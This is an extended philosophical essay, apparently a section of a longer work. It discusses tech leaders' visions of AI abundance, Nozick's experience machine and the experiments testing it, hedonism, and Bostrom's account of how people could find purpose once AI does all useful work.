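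404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* says that the future Zuckerberg describes "sounds less social than ever". That is a little unfair to his examples, which include baking with his daughter, designing a robot with her, and smart glasses meant to keep their wearer present with other people. The Romanian news site HotNews.ro makes a more careful criticism. Its writer doesn't mind an AI booking a restaurant table, since that effort has no value of its own. But an agent could also remind a man to call his mother, choose her present and suggest what to say to her, and the writer asks who would then be making the effort of being her son. This is a possible harm of the kind premise 3 describes, though the writer has no evidence yet that people will use their agents this way.

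Zuckerberg differs most from Amodei on work. He predicts that AI will increase employment over time, because people always want new things and find new problems to solve. He says that 90 per cent of people were farmers before the industrial revolution, and that there were no app developers a generation ago. He expects future jobs to include one-person studios that design custom toys or furniture, builders of imaginary worlds, and "personal biologists" who devise treatments for individual patients. If he is right, people will keep the purpose that comes from doing something others need, and much of the objection will not apply to the future he describes.

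His main economic argument is that computing power will always be limited. Even a machine that does every job better than people can't do everything at once, so it makes sense to use it for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people. Suppose an AI could do a month of Joan's old bookkeeping in an hour, and a drug company would pay $2,000 for that hour of computing. The builders' merchant would also have to pay $2,000, so he would save money by hiring Joan for anything less than that a month. But if computing became so plentiful that the hour cost $5, the merchant would have no financial reason to pay Joan more than $5 a month.

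So the argument holds for Joan's job only while computing stays expensive. Zuckerberg also promises everyone computing at the lowest possible price, and the further that price falls, the less Joan can charge. Amodei accepts the same reasoning for the near future, including a short while after powerful AI arrives, but in the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and widely effective that the argument no longer works. The two disagree mainly about how scarce computing will be compared with the demand for new inventions, and neither gives an estimate.

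Zuckerberg's other large promise is to spread superintelligence so widely that individuals, companies and governments keep one another in check. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. But his plan would not give everyone the same amount, because Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing to those who can pay. A rich litigant could then gain an advantage by buying a lawyer that thinks for longer, unless legal cases turn out to be simple enough that the extra thinking makes no difference. A Southeast Asian rejoinder published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that Zuckerberg's earlier promises warrant scrutiny.

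Zuckerberg says that history has shown "no single objective answer" to what a good life is, and that people should decide for themselves what matters. Meta's agents would therefore share their owner's goals and values instead of the company's. This view resembles a desire theory of well-being and has the same difficulty, since Joan's grandchildren, who have never had useful work, may not ask their agents to help them find any.

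### Piper's complaint and Hanania's reply

The journalist Kelsey Piper made this complaint in the autumn of 2026, in an essay called *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* She supposes that AI goes well and makes the world enormously rich. In a passage quoted in *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026), she says futurists envision a world in which GDP rises a hundredfold or even a thousandfold but which offers "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thinks people should be able to use AI that powerful to build a world they are eager to live in, rather than one they are unhappily resigned to.

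Piper asserts premise 1 when she says that futurists describe growth and little else that would appeal to most people. She also comes close to the strong reading of the objection, but she doesn't think that technology makes a disappointing future inevitable. She complains that people with very ambitious expectations of AI have only modest expectations of life.

Her description doesn't fit every author. Amodei describes cures for diseases that most families will encounter, and many people eagerly look forward to such cures. Even growth alone would mean very different things in rich and poor countries. If output rose a hundredfold everywhere, output per person in sub-Saharan Africa would go from about $2,000 a year to $200,000, more than two and a half times the present American figure. In the United States it would go from $75,000 to $7.5 million, and it is much less obvious what a healthy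 American with a comfortable income would do with the extra money. Piper's "most of us" is more convincing when applied to people who already have most of what money can buy.

Richard Hanania, an American essayist, replied in November 2026 with *Humans Were Never in Control*, subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible". He likes Piper and thinks she is a good journalist, but her essay annoyed him. He summarises her view as the claim that a future of prosperity "beyond our wildest imaginations" might "kind of suck".

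This reply is better understood as an objection to the conclusion than to premise 1, because futurists may have described the future badly even if people have never been in control. The strong reading compares future lives with ordinary lives today. If ordinary people have never controlled the direction of their societies, they lose nothing in a future where they still don't. Joan, for example, had no influence over the course of history when she kept accounts for a builders' merchant.

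Hanania's point is a good answer to the newsletter writer who fears that humans will become passive spectators, since most people have always been spectators of scientific progress. It is a weaker answer to Piper, because although Joan never controlled history, her employer depended on her, and she could lose that. Something people have never had can also still be possible to provide. Smallpox afflicted people for many centuries before vaccination eradicated it, and Piper is asking what people could do with a far more powerful technology.

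In an earlier essay, *Stop Talking about AI Job Loss and Take Productivity Seriously*, Hanania disputed premise 3 more directly. He argued that there will always be work, even if machines can do literally everything that people do, better and more cheaply. This goes further than Zuckerberg's prediction. A reader who agreed with him commented that only a minority of people do important productive work even now, and asked whether the average person would notice if the share of work that is objectively important fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The reader expects entertainment, make-work and status games to occupy everyone else. Many of them might not notice, but that is partly because people usually believe that their own work is useful to somebody. They could find this harder to believe once a machine could visibly do the same job for free.

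### What the companies leave for people to decide

The best defence of the companies is that they promise what nearly everyone wants and let people decide the rest for themselves. Similarly, nobody expects a vaccine maker to explain what the children it saves should live for. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all agree that it is better for a child not to die of leukaemia, but they would disagree about what the ideal friendship is like. Many people would also be alarmed if a technology company described it for them.

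Amodei makes an argument of this kind at the end of his essay. Most people readily accept that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and it is easy to go on to accept that all children deserve the same protection. He thinks that following simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy to their conclusion leads to the rule of law and democracy, so he believes that many different attempts to imagine a good world produce roughly similar visions. On this view, he writes more about disease than about love because he has more to say about disease that others would accept.

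The defence works well against the weak reading of the objection. It works better for Amodei than for Zuckerberg, who wants Meta's agents to work on people's relationships and hobbies rather than leave them alone. It works against the strong reading only if people in that future could supply the rest for themselves. Critics can reply that three problems would remain after AI had removed the harms everyone recognises.

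One of these is status. If *n* people compare themselves on a single scale with no ties, their average rank is (*n* + 1)/2 and someone is always last, however rich or healthy they all become. People could compete on many different scales, as Ngo suggests, but the essays of Amodei and Zuckerberg are about making everyone better off in absolute terms.

Another is power, which Amodei admits AI will not distribute fairly by itself. One long-run economy he considers would have AI systems give people resources according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward, based on some judgement ultimately derived from human values. He says all of his suggestions have "tons of possible problems". This one would undermine the defence, because people whose income depended on an AI's assessment of their behaviour would not be free to work out the good life for themselves.

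Purpose remains a problem. Amodei is right that people don't need to be the best at something to enjoy it or care about it, but being second-best at a job is different from not being needed for it. A hospital needs its second-best nurse because the best one can't be on every ward. If it could make a copy of an even better nurse for every patient, it would no longer need either of them. Joan was probably never the best bookkeeper in town, but she could be proud of keeping the builders' merchant's accounts because he had nobody better to do the work.

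## Whether a life of engineered pleasure would be hollow

Joan might be able to regain her pride without the builders' merchant. Bostrom expects human nature to become "fully malleable" once people have solved their practical problems. A technician could then give her the feeling of doing good work directly, as strongly as she liked. Many people would call that pride hollow, which could mean three different things. The pleasure may rest on a falsehood, as it would if Joan believed that a nonexistent merchant depended on her. It may be shallow, with strong feelings about something trivial. Or no one may be feeling it, if what looks like a delighted woman is a machine with no inner life.

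A life can have one of these faults without the others. Someone who knowingly takes a drug for bliss may have no false beliefs, and someone in a perfect simulation could have an inner life as varied as anyone else's.

### Nozick's machine, step by step

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Its user floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain through electrodes, so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. In the 1974 version she comes out every two years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers Nozick's 1989 version, in which she stays in for life and forgets that she entered. Other people can have machines too, so she need not stay outside to help them.

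Anyone who wanted only pleasure would accept. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and philosophers have built an argument on that refusal:

1. For someone with an ordinary life, the machine offers much more pleasure than reality does.
2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
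4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people for its own sake is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well.

If the argument works, it refutes hedonism and every other theory on which only a person's own mental states can make her life better or worse. These include a version of desire theory on which how well her life goes depends only on whether she believes she is getting what she wants.

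Some hedonists attack step 1. The philosopher Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that the machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because AI was too primitive in its language, facial expressions and gestures. The part about language is now out of date, and Nozick had stipulated that the machine simulates love perfectly. Bramble also worried that a machine which wipes out the memory of entering might replace the user with somebody else. A hedonist could then easily explain refusing the machine as refusing to die. But most people would probably still hesitate even if the story specified that the user survives.

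Step 2 depends on how people answer when researchers ask whether they would accept the offer. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. According to the encyclopedia, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as that the machine might malfunction. Another tenth seemed to overreact, calling it scary or unnatural, though its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Without these two groups, roughly 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. Careless reading therefore can't explain why most students refused, unless their stated reasons differ from their real ones, which Weijers thinks is possible.

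Philosophers also sometimes break the rules of the thought experiment. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) found such lapses among 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the other people who did. One philosopher, for example, answered that a girlfriend would be sad.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that people care about reality for its own sake. If that claim is true, money is not a good counterexample to step 4. Most people care about money, and nobody concludes that it is good in itself, but people care about it mainly for what it buys.

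### What people choose when the starting point changes

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) think that experiments undermine both step 2 and step 3. The main suspected influence on people's answers is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. Only about 10 per cent took the chance to swap, although about half should have received the item they liked less. If the same reluctance leads people to refuse the machine, their refusal is weak evidence about the value of reality.

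Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the study, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a visitor telling them that their whole life so far had been an experience machine's program, and that they could stay in it or leave. When the visitor said nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose to leave. When the visitor said they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did, and when the visitor said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. In another version, the visitor said only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay, compared with 46 per cent in the first version. Each version went to only about 24 students.

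The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13 per cent result, which makes the reversal look more complete than it was. Students' reluctance to go to prison can be explained without status quo bias. The Monaco result is better evidence of the bias, since half of the students turned down a real life that sounds wonderful. But in the reversed scenario, status quo bias also favours staying in the machine. More than half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives still chose to leave, which is hard to explain unless reality, or curiosity about it, mattered to them.

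Weijers tried to write a scenario that was biased towards neither the machine nor reality. In it, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other. Respondents had to say which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and society. About 55 per cent of the 77 students chose the machine, but the sample is too small to distinguish that result from an even split. Weijers concludes that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

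*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) later broke down the 40-point gap between the answers to Nozick's scenario and the answers about Boris. Removing irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality for the other 12. So status quo bias is probably only part of why people refuse Nozick's offer, even if choosing for a stranger also weakens that bias.

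An even split does not support hedonism either. Suppose the machine would give Boris *p* more units of pleasure than reality, and contact with reality is worth *r* units to him. He does better in the machine whenever *p* is greater than *r*. Hedonists hold that *r* is zero, but someone who thinks that *p* is 50 and *r* is 10 will also send him to the machine. Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that many people think contact with reality is good for us but a lot of pleasure is better.

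Testing whether *r* is zero requires making *p* zero. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them (90 per cent) chose reality for him, and most said they did so because reality mattered in itself.

Hedonists answer this with what they call the freebie problem. If Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, then even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose reality for him, because he has a 1 per cent chance of gaining *r* and nothing to lose. The 90 per cent may therefore have chosen reality because Boris gave up nothing for it, so their votes can't show how much reality is worth. The encyclopedia adds that Rowland should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no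 difference, but this doesn't resolve the freebie problem.

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, concludes that no version of the experience machine proves hedonism false. Buscicchi also wrote the encyclopedia's article, and Weijers supervised his thesis, so the case against Nozick comes from a smaller group of people than the number of publications suggests. The experiments do show that a first reaction to Nozick's story is not enough to refute hedonism. They also suggest that most people give reality some weight, and that many would trade it for enough pleasure.

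### Real places and real people

In 2011 Basil Smith, another critic of the experiments, explained De Brigard's results differently. He argued that students who left the machine would lose their friends and home, and that it is perfectly rational to want to keep them. But those friends were part of the program. If it was rational to stay for them, people can have good reason to value friends who do not exist, which Weijers takes as support for hedonism.

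Weijers then tested how much relationships matter. He offered 140 Americans a place in a machine that serves one person at a time, with enhanced simulations of their favourite people, more enjoyment and no illness, and 42 per cent said it would be best for them to accept. Another 101 people got the same offer but also read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68 per cent of them said the same. Weijers concludes that we care more about people than about reality.

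Much of what looks like attachment to reality seems to be attachment to particular people. If so, Joan has more reason to care whether Rui exists than whether the view from her window is real. But the result is also partly a problem for critics of engineered happiness, because two-thirds of the second group preferred copies of the people they loved to a world where they could still have met somebody new. The extra pleasure and perfect health must have been part of the attraction, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the company.

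A virtual world also need not deceive or isolate anyone. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to users of Second Life, an online world in which people find meaning and fulfilment. They know it is virtual, and most of the characters they talk to are controlled by other people. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* suggests that utopia's inhabitants might all live in one virtual universe run by a benevolent superintelligence. The trees there would be computer code, but if the neighbours were conscious and everyone knew the trees were simulated, there would be little reason to call life there false.

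### Bliss that responds to something

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people chose pleasure when it came from a machine and 53 per cent when it came from an "experience pill". Pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, but this one also differs from the machine because it changes how people feel without changing their understanding of the world. If Joan took it, she would feel marvellous while knowing that her son had not called. The pill therefore raises a different question, according to the encyclopedia, about whether feelings have to suit the situation.

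An experiment by Inglis in 2021 comes closest to testing the charge of shallowness by itself. It described a machine that produces a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual reality that could mislead its users. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university whether a world with every sentient being in such a machine was a good future that people should want to achieve, and only 5.3 per cent said yes. Some may have imagined that the high would be boring, which contradicts the story, or felt the disgust that many readers feel at *Brave New World*. Asking about everybody may also have led participants to think about right and wrong instead of what is good for each user.

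Bostrom replies that engineered pleasure need not be hollow. Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without the events that usually cause it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom thinks the idea repels people because its nearest equivalents today, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. The reviewer imagines a better kind, in which someone walks through the woods at sunrise and feels the joy of a first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at first glimpsing relativity and the ecstasy of St Teresa. Another reviewer, Hammerton, reports that Bostrom would combine pleasure with experiences of "heartrending beauty" and improve people's minds so that the experiences engaged them fully. They might become as perceptive about literature as the critic Harold Bloom.

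This is a good reply to anyone who expects engineered pleasure to be crude or monotonous. Bostrom also points out that a pleasure need not be profound to be worth having. A cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one on their 100th, and it would be odd to call that pleasure hollow.

But a pleasure can be rich and still not be a response to anything. The reviewer's walker feels the joy of a birth when there is no baby, and the excitement of a discovery she has not made. A different walker might have an improved brain that lets her pick out every bird in the wood by its song, and be overjoyed at what she hears. If both were moved to a multi-storey car park, the second would want to go back to the wood, but the first would be as ecstatic as before, which suggests that the wood had little to do with her joy.

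The same difference matters if people run out of great art, which could happen in a life of a billion years. Bostrom suggests that they could gradually adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to draw finer distinctions. Learning to draw finer distinctions can reveal real differences, as when a wine taster learns to tell apart wines from two neighbouring vineyards. But if someone's standards shift until a blank page enthrals her, she has discovered nothing in the page, even if her admiration is sincere.

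Technicians could also induce a sense of significance. People often call a mystical vision or an MDMA trip the most meaningful experience of their lives, and Astral Codex Ten supposes that people in a deep utopia could have such experiences whenever they liked. Suppose Joan has become discouraged about the letters and goes to a clinic for help.

One treatment might restore her interest in what the letters contain. She notices her grandmother's jokes again, and an old quarrel with a sister that the family never mentioned, and she feels that these things matter. The feeling came from a clinic, but that hardly counts against it, since an antidepressant can also let people care about things that were already worth caring about.

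Another treatment might attach the same feeling to whatever Joan happens to be doing, so that sorting buttons by size would feel as important as reading the letters. She would then have only the caring, which is one of the two things Susan Wolf's formula for meaning requires. She need not believe anything false, since she may know from the consent form that buttons matter no more than they did before the treatment. But the feeling would no longer depend on how her life was going, so if her son stopped calling altogether, she would lack the ache that might have made her phone him.

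A pleasure is not shallow just because someone engineered it. Pleasure or significance is shallow if it would stay the same whatever happened. Much of what Bostrom describes would be deep by this test, because it improves what people can perceive and understand, but the technology he imagines could produce either kind.

### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society far richer and more technologically advanced than ours, full of intricate and intelligent systems, in which nothing is conscious. He calls it a "Disneyland with no children" because no one is there to enjoy it.

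He arrives at this image by thinking about economic competition between digital minds. Some of these minds might have experiences while others do the same work without any. If the ones without experiences are cheaper to run, firms that use them will undercut firms that don't, and customers who care only about the product will not notice the change. This could produce an empty world without anyone wanting one. It would not happen if consciousness comes automatically with intelligence, or if people protect conscious minds from this competition.

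A society with no conscious beings would have zero total well-being even if its GDP had risen a thousandfold, so output would be no guide to how well it was doing. There would be no suffering, and the outcome would be terrible only because so many good lives could have existed instead.

People hoping for better lives might also bring about a future in which no one feels anything. Suppose they take the advice of the narrator of Bostrom's letter and leave their bodies behind, and the first volunteers' digital copies behave exactly like the originals but feel nothing. A cheerful man's copy would tell his family that he had never been happier, because the man himself would have said so, and the family might decide to join him. The copies would say the same thing if they were conscious, so their testimony can't show whether they are.

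Bostrom himself named this danger. But any vision of a future with trillions of digital people depends on those people being conscious. If only one in a thousand were, the population would be a thousandth of the claimed size, however active it looked.

The emptiness can also be partial. Joan could live on a street of delightful neighbours and be the only one who feels anything. Hedonists would count one life on the street instead of thirty, and would object strongly if people had once lived in the other houses. Whether Joan's own life is worse because her neighbours feel nothing is the same question raised earlier about Rui.

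### The hedonist's best reply

Hedonists can appeal to the "experience requirement", a principle that many people find plausible. It holds that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. Bramble bases his case on it in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. If Joan never suspects anything and Rui's letters comfort her as much as a friend's would, a critic has to explain how a fact about a computer in Porto can be bad for her. The critic may think it was wrong to deceive her, or feel sad on her behalf, but neither makes her life worse for her.

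The hardest case for this reply is Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman. In one life, his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, everyone is only pretending for personal gain, but he never finds out and feels exactly the same. Most people think the first life is better for him. Status quo bias can't explain this judgement, because the example has no strange machine and doesn't ask anyone to leave a familiar life. Weijers, a leading critic of Nozick's story, grants that Kagan's example seems to show that pleasures based on deception are worth less than true ones, but he allows that it may also be misleading.

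A hedonist can still try to explain the judgement away. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer discuss a similar pair of lives, one spent making real discoveries and the other spent only seeming to make them. They suggest that people prefer the real life because it does more good for the world, which is a moral consideration separate from what is good for the person living it. This explanation works less well for the businessman, since we seem to pity him for his own loss.

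Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) offers a more general explanation, that even the desire for reality grows out of the desire for pleasure. People who believe false things about their marriage or savings usually suffer for it eventually, so we might well learn to hate deception even if the suffering were the only bad thing about it. Its weakness is that pleasure must underlie every desire, but people who turn down the experience machine appear to want something else, so Silverstein has to say that they are pursuing pleasure without knowing it.

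The experience requirement can't settle the dispute by itself, because anyone who thinks the businessman is worse off already rejects it. People who have not studied philosophy seem to take both sides. When Weijers asks them whether an event can make their lives go worse if they never experience its effects, they answer confidently, but they often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their backs. Hedonism is still a consistent position, but hedonists must accept that the businessman has lost nothing.

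One can also accept the requirement without being a hedonist. Van der Deijl uses it to divide theories of well-being, and several theories besides hedonism include it. Under one of these, variety or a sense of understanding might be good regardless of how pleasant it is. Its supporters could object to a constant high but not to a perfect simulation. The table shows when a life would be hollow under each kind of theory.

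| Theory | Pleasure that rests on falsehood | Shallow pleasure | Nobody there to feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Only if the person finds out and suffers | No on Bentham's measure; perhaps on Mill's | Yes |
| Theories that count other experiences besides pleasure | Only if it changes the experience | Yes, if the experience lacks variety or understanding | Yes |
| Desire theory | Yes, if she wants the real thing | Yes, if she wants more than the feeling | Only if wanting requires consciousness |
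| Objective-list theory | Yes, if friendship or knowledge is on the list | Yes, if achievement or understanding is on the list | Yes, if the goods on the list need a conscious subject |

Hedonists can therefore object most clearly to an empty civilisation, but they have the least reason to object to Joan's friendship with Rui. Objective-list theorists can object to both, but they have to explain why a machine that proves theorems and feels nothing has no knowledge or achievements that are good for it.

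Desire theory gives the least stable answers. Most people want to live in reality, so the experience machine would frustrate that desire. But the minority who want to enter it would, on this theory, have better lives inside. If human nature becomes malleable, a clinic could also change what people want before it changes anything else. Joan could have it remove her wish for Rui to be real, and the theory would then give her no reason to regret that he isn't. Desire theorists who count only fully informed wishes would still have to decide whether to consult Joan as she was before the clinic or after it.

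## What people would live for if their effort were not needed

A clinic could make Joan feel that her mornings matter, but she would still have nothing to do that anybody needed. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is the fullest treatment of this problem by someone who hopes for such a future. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he says he isn't trying to sell utopia in the book. He thinks life there could be wonderful, but that people might have to give up or rethink some of their values, mainly purpose.

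For Bostrom, a purpose is something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's different abilities. The man's goal of keeping 3,732 hairs on his head doesn't count, because it isn't worth achieving. Joan had a purpose in her bookkeeping, at least until a machine could do it.

### From better government to a new human nature

Bostrom ranks utopias by how much of the human condition they change. Daniel Smith, who blogs for The Times of Israel, describes the ones that change less of it, and Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes the ones that change more.

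1. In a governance and culture utopia, people run society better, perhaps on feminist or Marxist lines, but they still have to deal with scarcity.
2. In a post-scarcity utopia, everyone has plenty. Medieval peasants dreamed of one called the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese.
3. In a post-work utopia, machines do people's jobs as well.
4. In a post-instrumental utopia, there is virtually nothing a human can do that an AI can't do better, including what people do for themselves.
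5. In a plastic utopia, people can reshape anything they like, including their own bodies and mental states.

Joan lives somewhere between the third rung and the fourth. She has no job, but she can't yet have Portuguese installed in her brain.

Many people already have a full fridge and can order food by tapping a screen, which is close to the Land of Cockaigne, but most of them still work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom thinks people work perhaps 25 per cent less than they did then and have used most of the gain to buy more, often to outdo their neighbours. Economic growth cannot satisfy everyone who wants to outdo others, because two billionaires cannot each own the longest yacht in the world.

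People in a post-work utopia could therefore still want more than they had. But the billionaire with the 200-metre yacht couldn't earn a longer one by taking a job, because an AI would do the job better and more cheaply. This is a reply to Zuckerberg's argument that endless wants will keep people employed. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, and told Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that customers might insist on a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine had the same abilities.

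### Losing the job and losing the point of it

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". His remedy is a culture of leisure that would teach people to enjoy hobbies, the arts, nature, games, food and conversation. Schools would have to change completely, because they now prepare children to be useful.

John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, welcomes this future in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, quotes Danaher's claim that "Work is bad for most people most of the time." In Mindscape's *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* (2020), Danaher defines work as using one's skills in return for economic reward. By this definition, any activity can be done either as work or outside it. If work ended, Joan would lose her wages, but she could still keep ledgers all day if she liked.

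Danaher doesn't think the end of work is inevitable, but he doubts that people will always find new tasks to do alongside machines. He cites researchers who studied American labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that each robot a company used displaced three to six workers. They still found a net loss of jobs after accounting for any new ones in other industries.

Joan would probably not enjoy keeping ledgers for a builders' merchant who had no use for them. Bostrom's deeper problem is that the same thing could happen to what people do outside their jobs. According to Hammerton, Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep. Someone who runs for the sake of her heart would then lose that reason to run, though she might still run because she loves it. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* gives shopping as another example, and reports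 that Bostrom finds a large practical component in many activities that people consider good in themselves.

Learning would be harder to make redundant. To put knowledge of a language directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read the state of perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing the person's character too much, before altering the connections. Bostrom told Bi that this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists, the best ways to learn are traditional ones such as reading, thinking and talking.

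After that, Joan could wake up one morning speaking her grandmother's dialect. She can already ignore a machine translation of the whole box of letters because she wants to read them herself. The new technology would let her read them herself without lessons. Her only remaining reasons for taking lessons would be that she wanted to learn the dialect by her own effort or that she enjoyed them.

Bostrom compares the practical demands of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together and gives them shape. He asks what would give people's lives structure if they no longer had to earn the rent or brush their teeth. Joan's lessons suggest part of an answer. If she wants only a result, she has a reason to act only when acting is her best way to get it, which it never would be in a post-instrumental world. But if she also wants to achieve the result herself, no machine can do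 that for her. Purpose in utopia would depend largely on how many such goals people had and whether those goals were worth having.

### Five defences against futility

Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against the loss of purpose. He thinks the end of disease, poverty and other evils might be reason enough to want utopia, but he sets that aside and asks what good things life there could contain.

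He starts with pleasure, which he told Clearer Thinking is intellectually uninteresting but might be the single most important thing. He then adds "experience texture", the richer mental content that can accompany a pleasure. People could take delight in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He compares this to some traditional ideas of heaven, in which souls contemplate God and feel love and happiness in response.

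Someone could have all of this while lying on a sofa. It would answer a critic who expected life in utopia to be miserable or stupid, but it would not answer Joan, who complains that she has nothing to do. Bostrom therefore adds activity that people value for its own sake. Most activities need a goal, even if it has no value apart from the activity, as with getting the ball into the hole in golf.

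The next defence is artificial purpose. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole and drop it in by hand, but her goal is to get it there with a golf club. People in utopia could build similar limits into their goals, so that asking an AI to finish the task would not count as success.

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits argued in the 1970s that "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles" could give people purpose in such a world. Suits called these attempts games, and Danaher follows him. Lederman prefers to call them "artificial projects", because they include learning a piece on the piano, running a marathon and even Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott's race to the South Pole.

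The polar example is less convincing than the others. Scott had hoped to use motorised sledges, but they failed and his men hauled their loads themselves. He wanted to be first at the Pole, and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there. He would have been glad to avoid the hauling, whereas a tourist who flies to Antarctica to ski the last degree of latitude has chosen an unnecessary obstacle.

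Artificial purpose can give people a reason to practise, concentrate and persist, but it can't make the result matter in the way a cure or a harvest does. A commenter on Lederman's essay guessed that most people had no hope of finding real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that rock climbing is part of who he is, though he isn't particularly good at it. He suspects that academics may be worse than other people at living for hobbies because they love their jobs.

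Bostrom's last defence is "sociocultural entanglement", which covers the purposes people get from one another and from their communities and traditions. If a tradition requires its members to perform a ritual, they can't keep it going by having robots perform it. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech. Someone who asks a friend to speak may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote every word, even if the speech was very good. Cuthbertson mentions handmade gifts and a child's drawing for her parents.

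These goals also require a particular person to act, but they are less arbitrary than the rules of golf. The bride wants to hear from her friend because of the years they have known each other, and would want to even if the friend had plenty of other things to do.

Bostrom expects people to discover more reasons of this sort once urgent needs are gone. He calls them "quiet values" and compares them to stars, which are hidden by the sun's brightness during the day. Honouring one's ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape might then deserve much more attention. People could pursue such things without exaggerating their importance. For example, a nurse with no more patients can reasonably spend her afternoons restoring the village chapel without believing that it is as important as her patients were.

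### The pledge to be sad

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents Bostrom's proposals as answers to increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Some people will think bliss from brain stimulation is cheating, so they can appreciate art instead. Others will want drama and the possibility of failure, so they can play sport or climb Everest. The hardest people to satisfy want to make a difference to the world, and for them he describes an arrangement between two people.

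Suppose Anna pledges to be sad unless Ben, who cares about her, climbs Everest. If she can't keep the pledge by willpower, she has her brain altered so that she will. Taking a helicopter to the summit wouldn't count, so Ben must climb to spare her the sadness. The pledge gives Ben a purpose, and giving him one gives Anna a purpose too.

The pledge gives Ben a reason to climb, and no machine can do it for him. But he is rescuing Anna from a danger she created so that he could rescue her. Suppose having a purpose adds 10 units to Ben's well-being, the cold and exhaustion take away 4, and Anna would lose 20 if he failed. If he is certain to succeed, they are together 6 units better off than if she had never made the pledge. Ben gets the whole gain, because Anna ends up where she started. If he has a one in ten chance of failing, the expected gain falls to 4, and at four in ten it becomes a loss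 of 2. Anna can raise the stakes for Ben only by risking more of her own happiness.

If Ben cared only about Anna's mood, he would take her to a clinic instead of going to Nepal, because technology that can make her sad can presumably cheer her up again. Bostrom's own version, which he admits is "a bit hokey", avoids this problem. In it, one friend wants the other to do something on his own, and he cares whether she gets what she wants. Removing Anna's wish at a clinic wouldn't give her what she wants.

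Whether the climb is worth Ben's trouble then depends on why Anna wants it. If she only wants him to have something to do, her wish adds little to the reason he could have given himself by taking up climbing. He has a much better reason if she wants it because their parents met on the mountain and always hoped one of the family would reach the top. Alexander finds the pledge gimmicky and suggests that competing in something like the World Cup would be a more natural version. Supporters have their own reasons for wanting their team to win, and would want it even if the players already had plenty of purpose.

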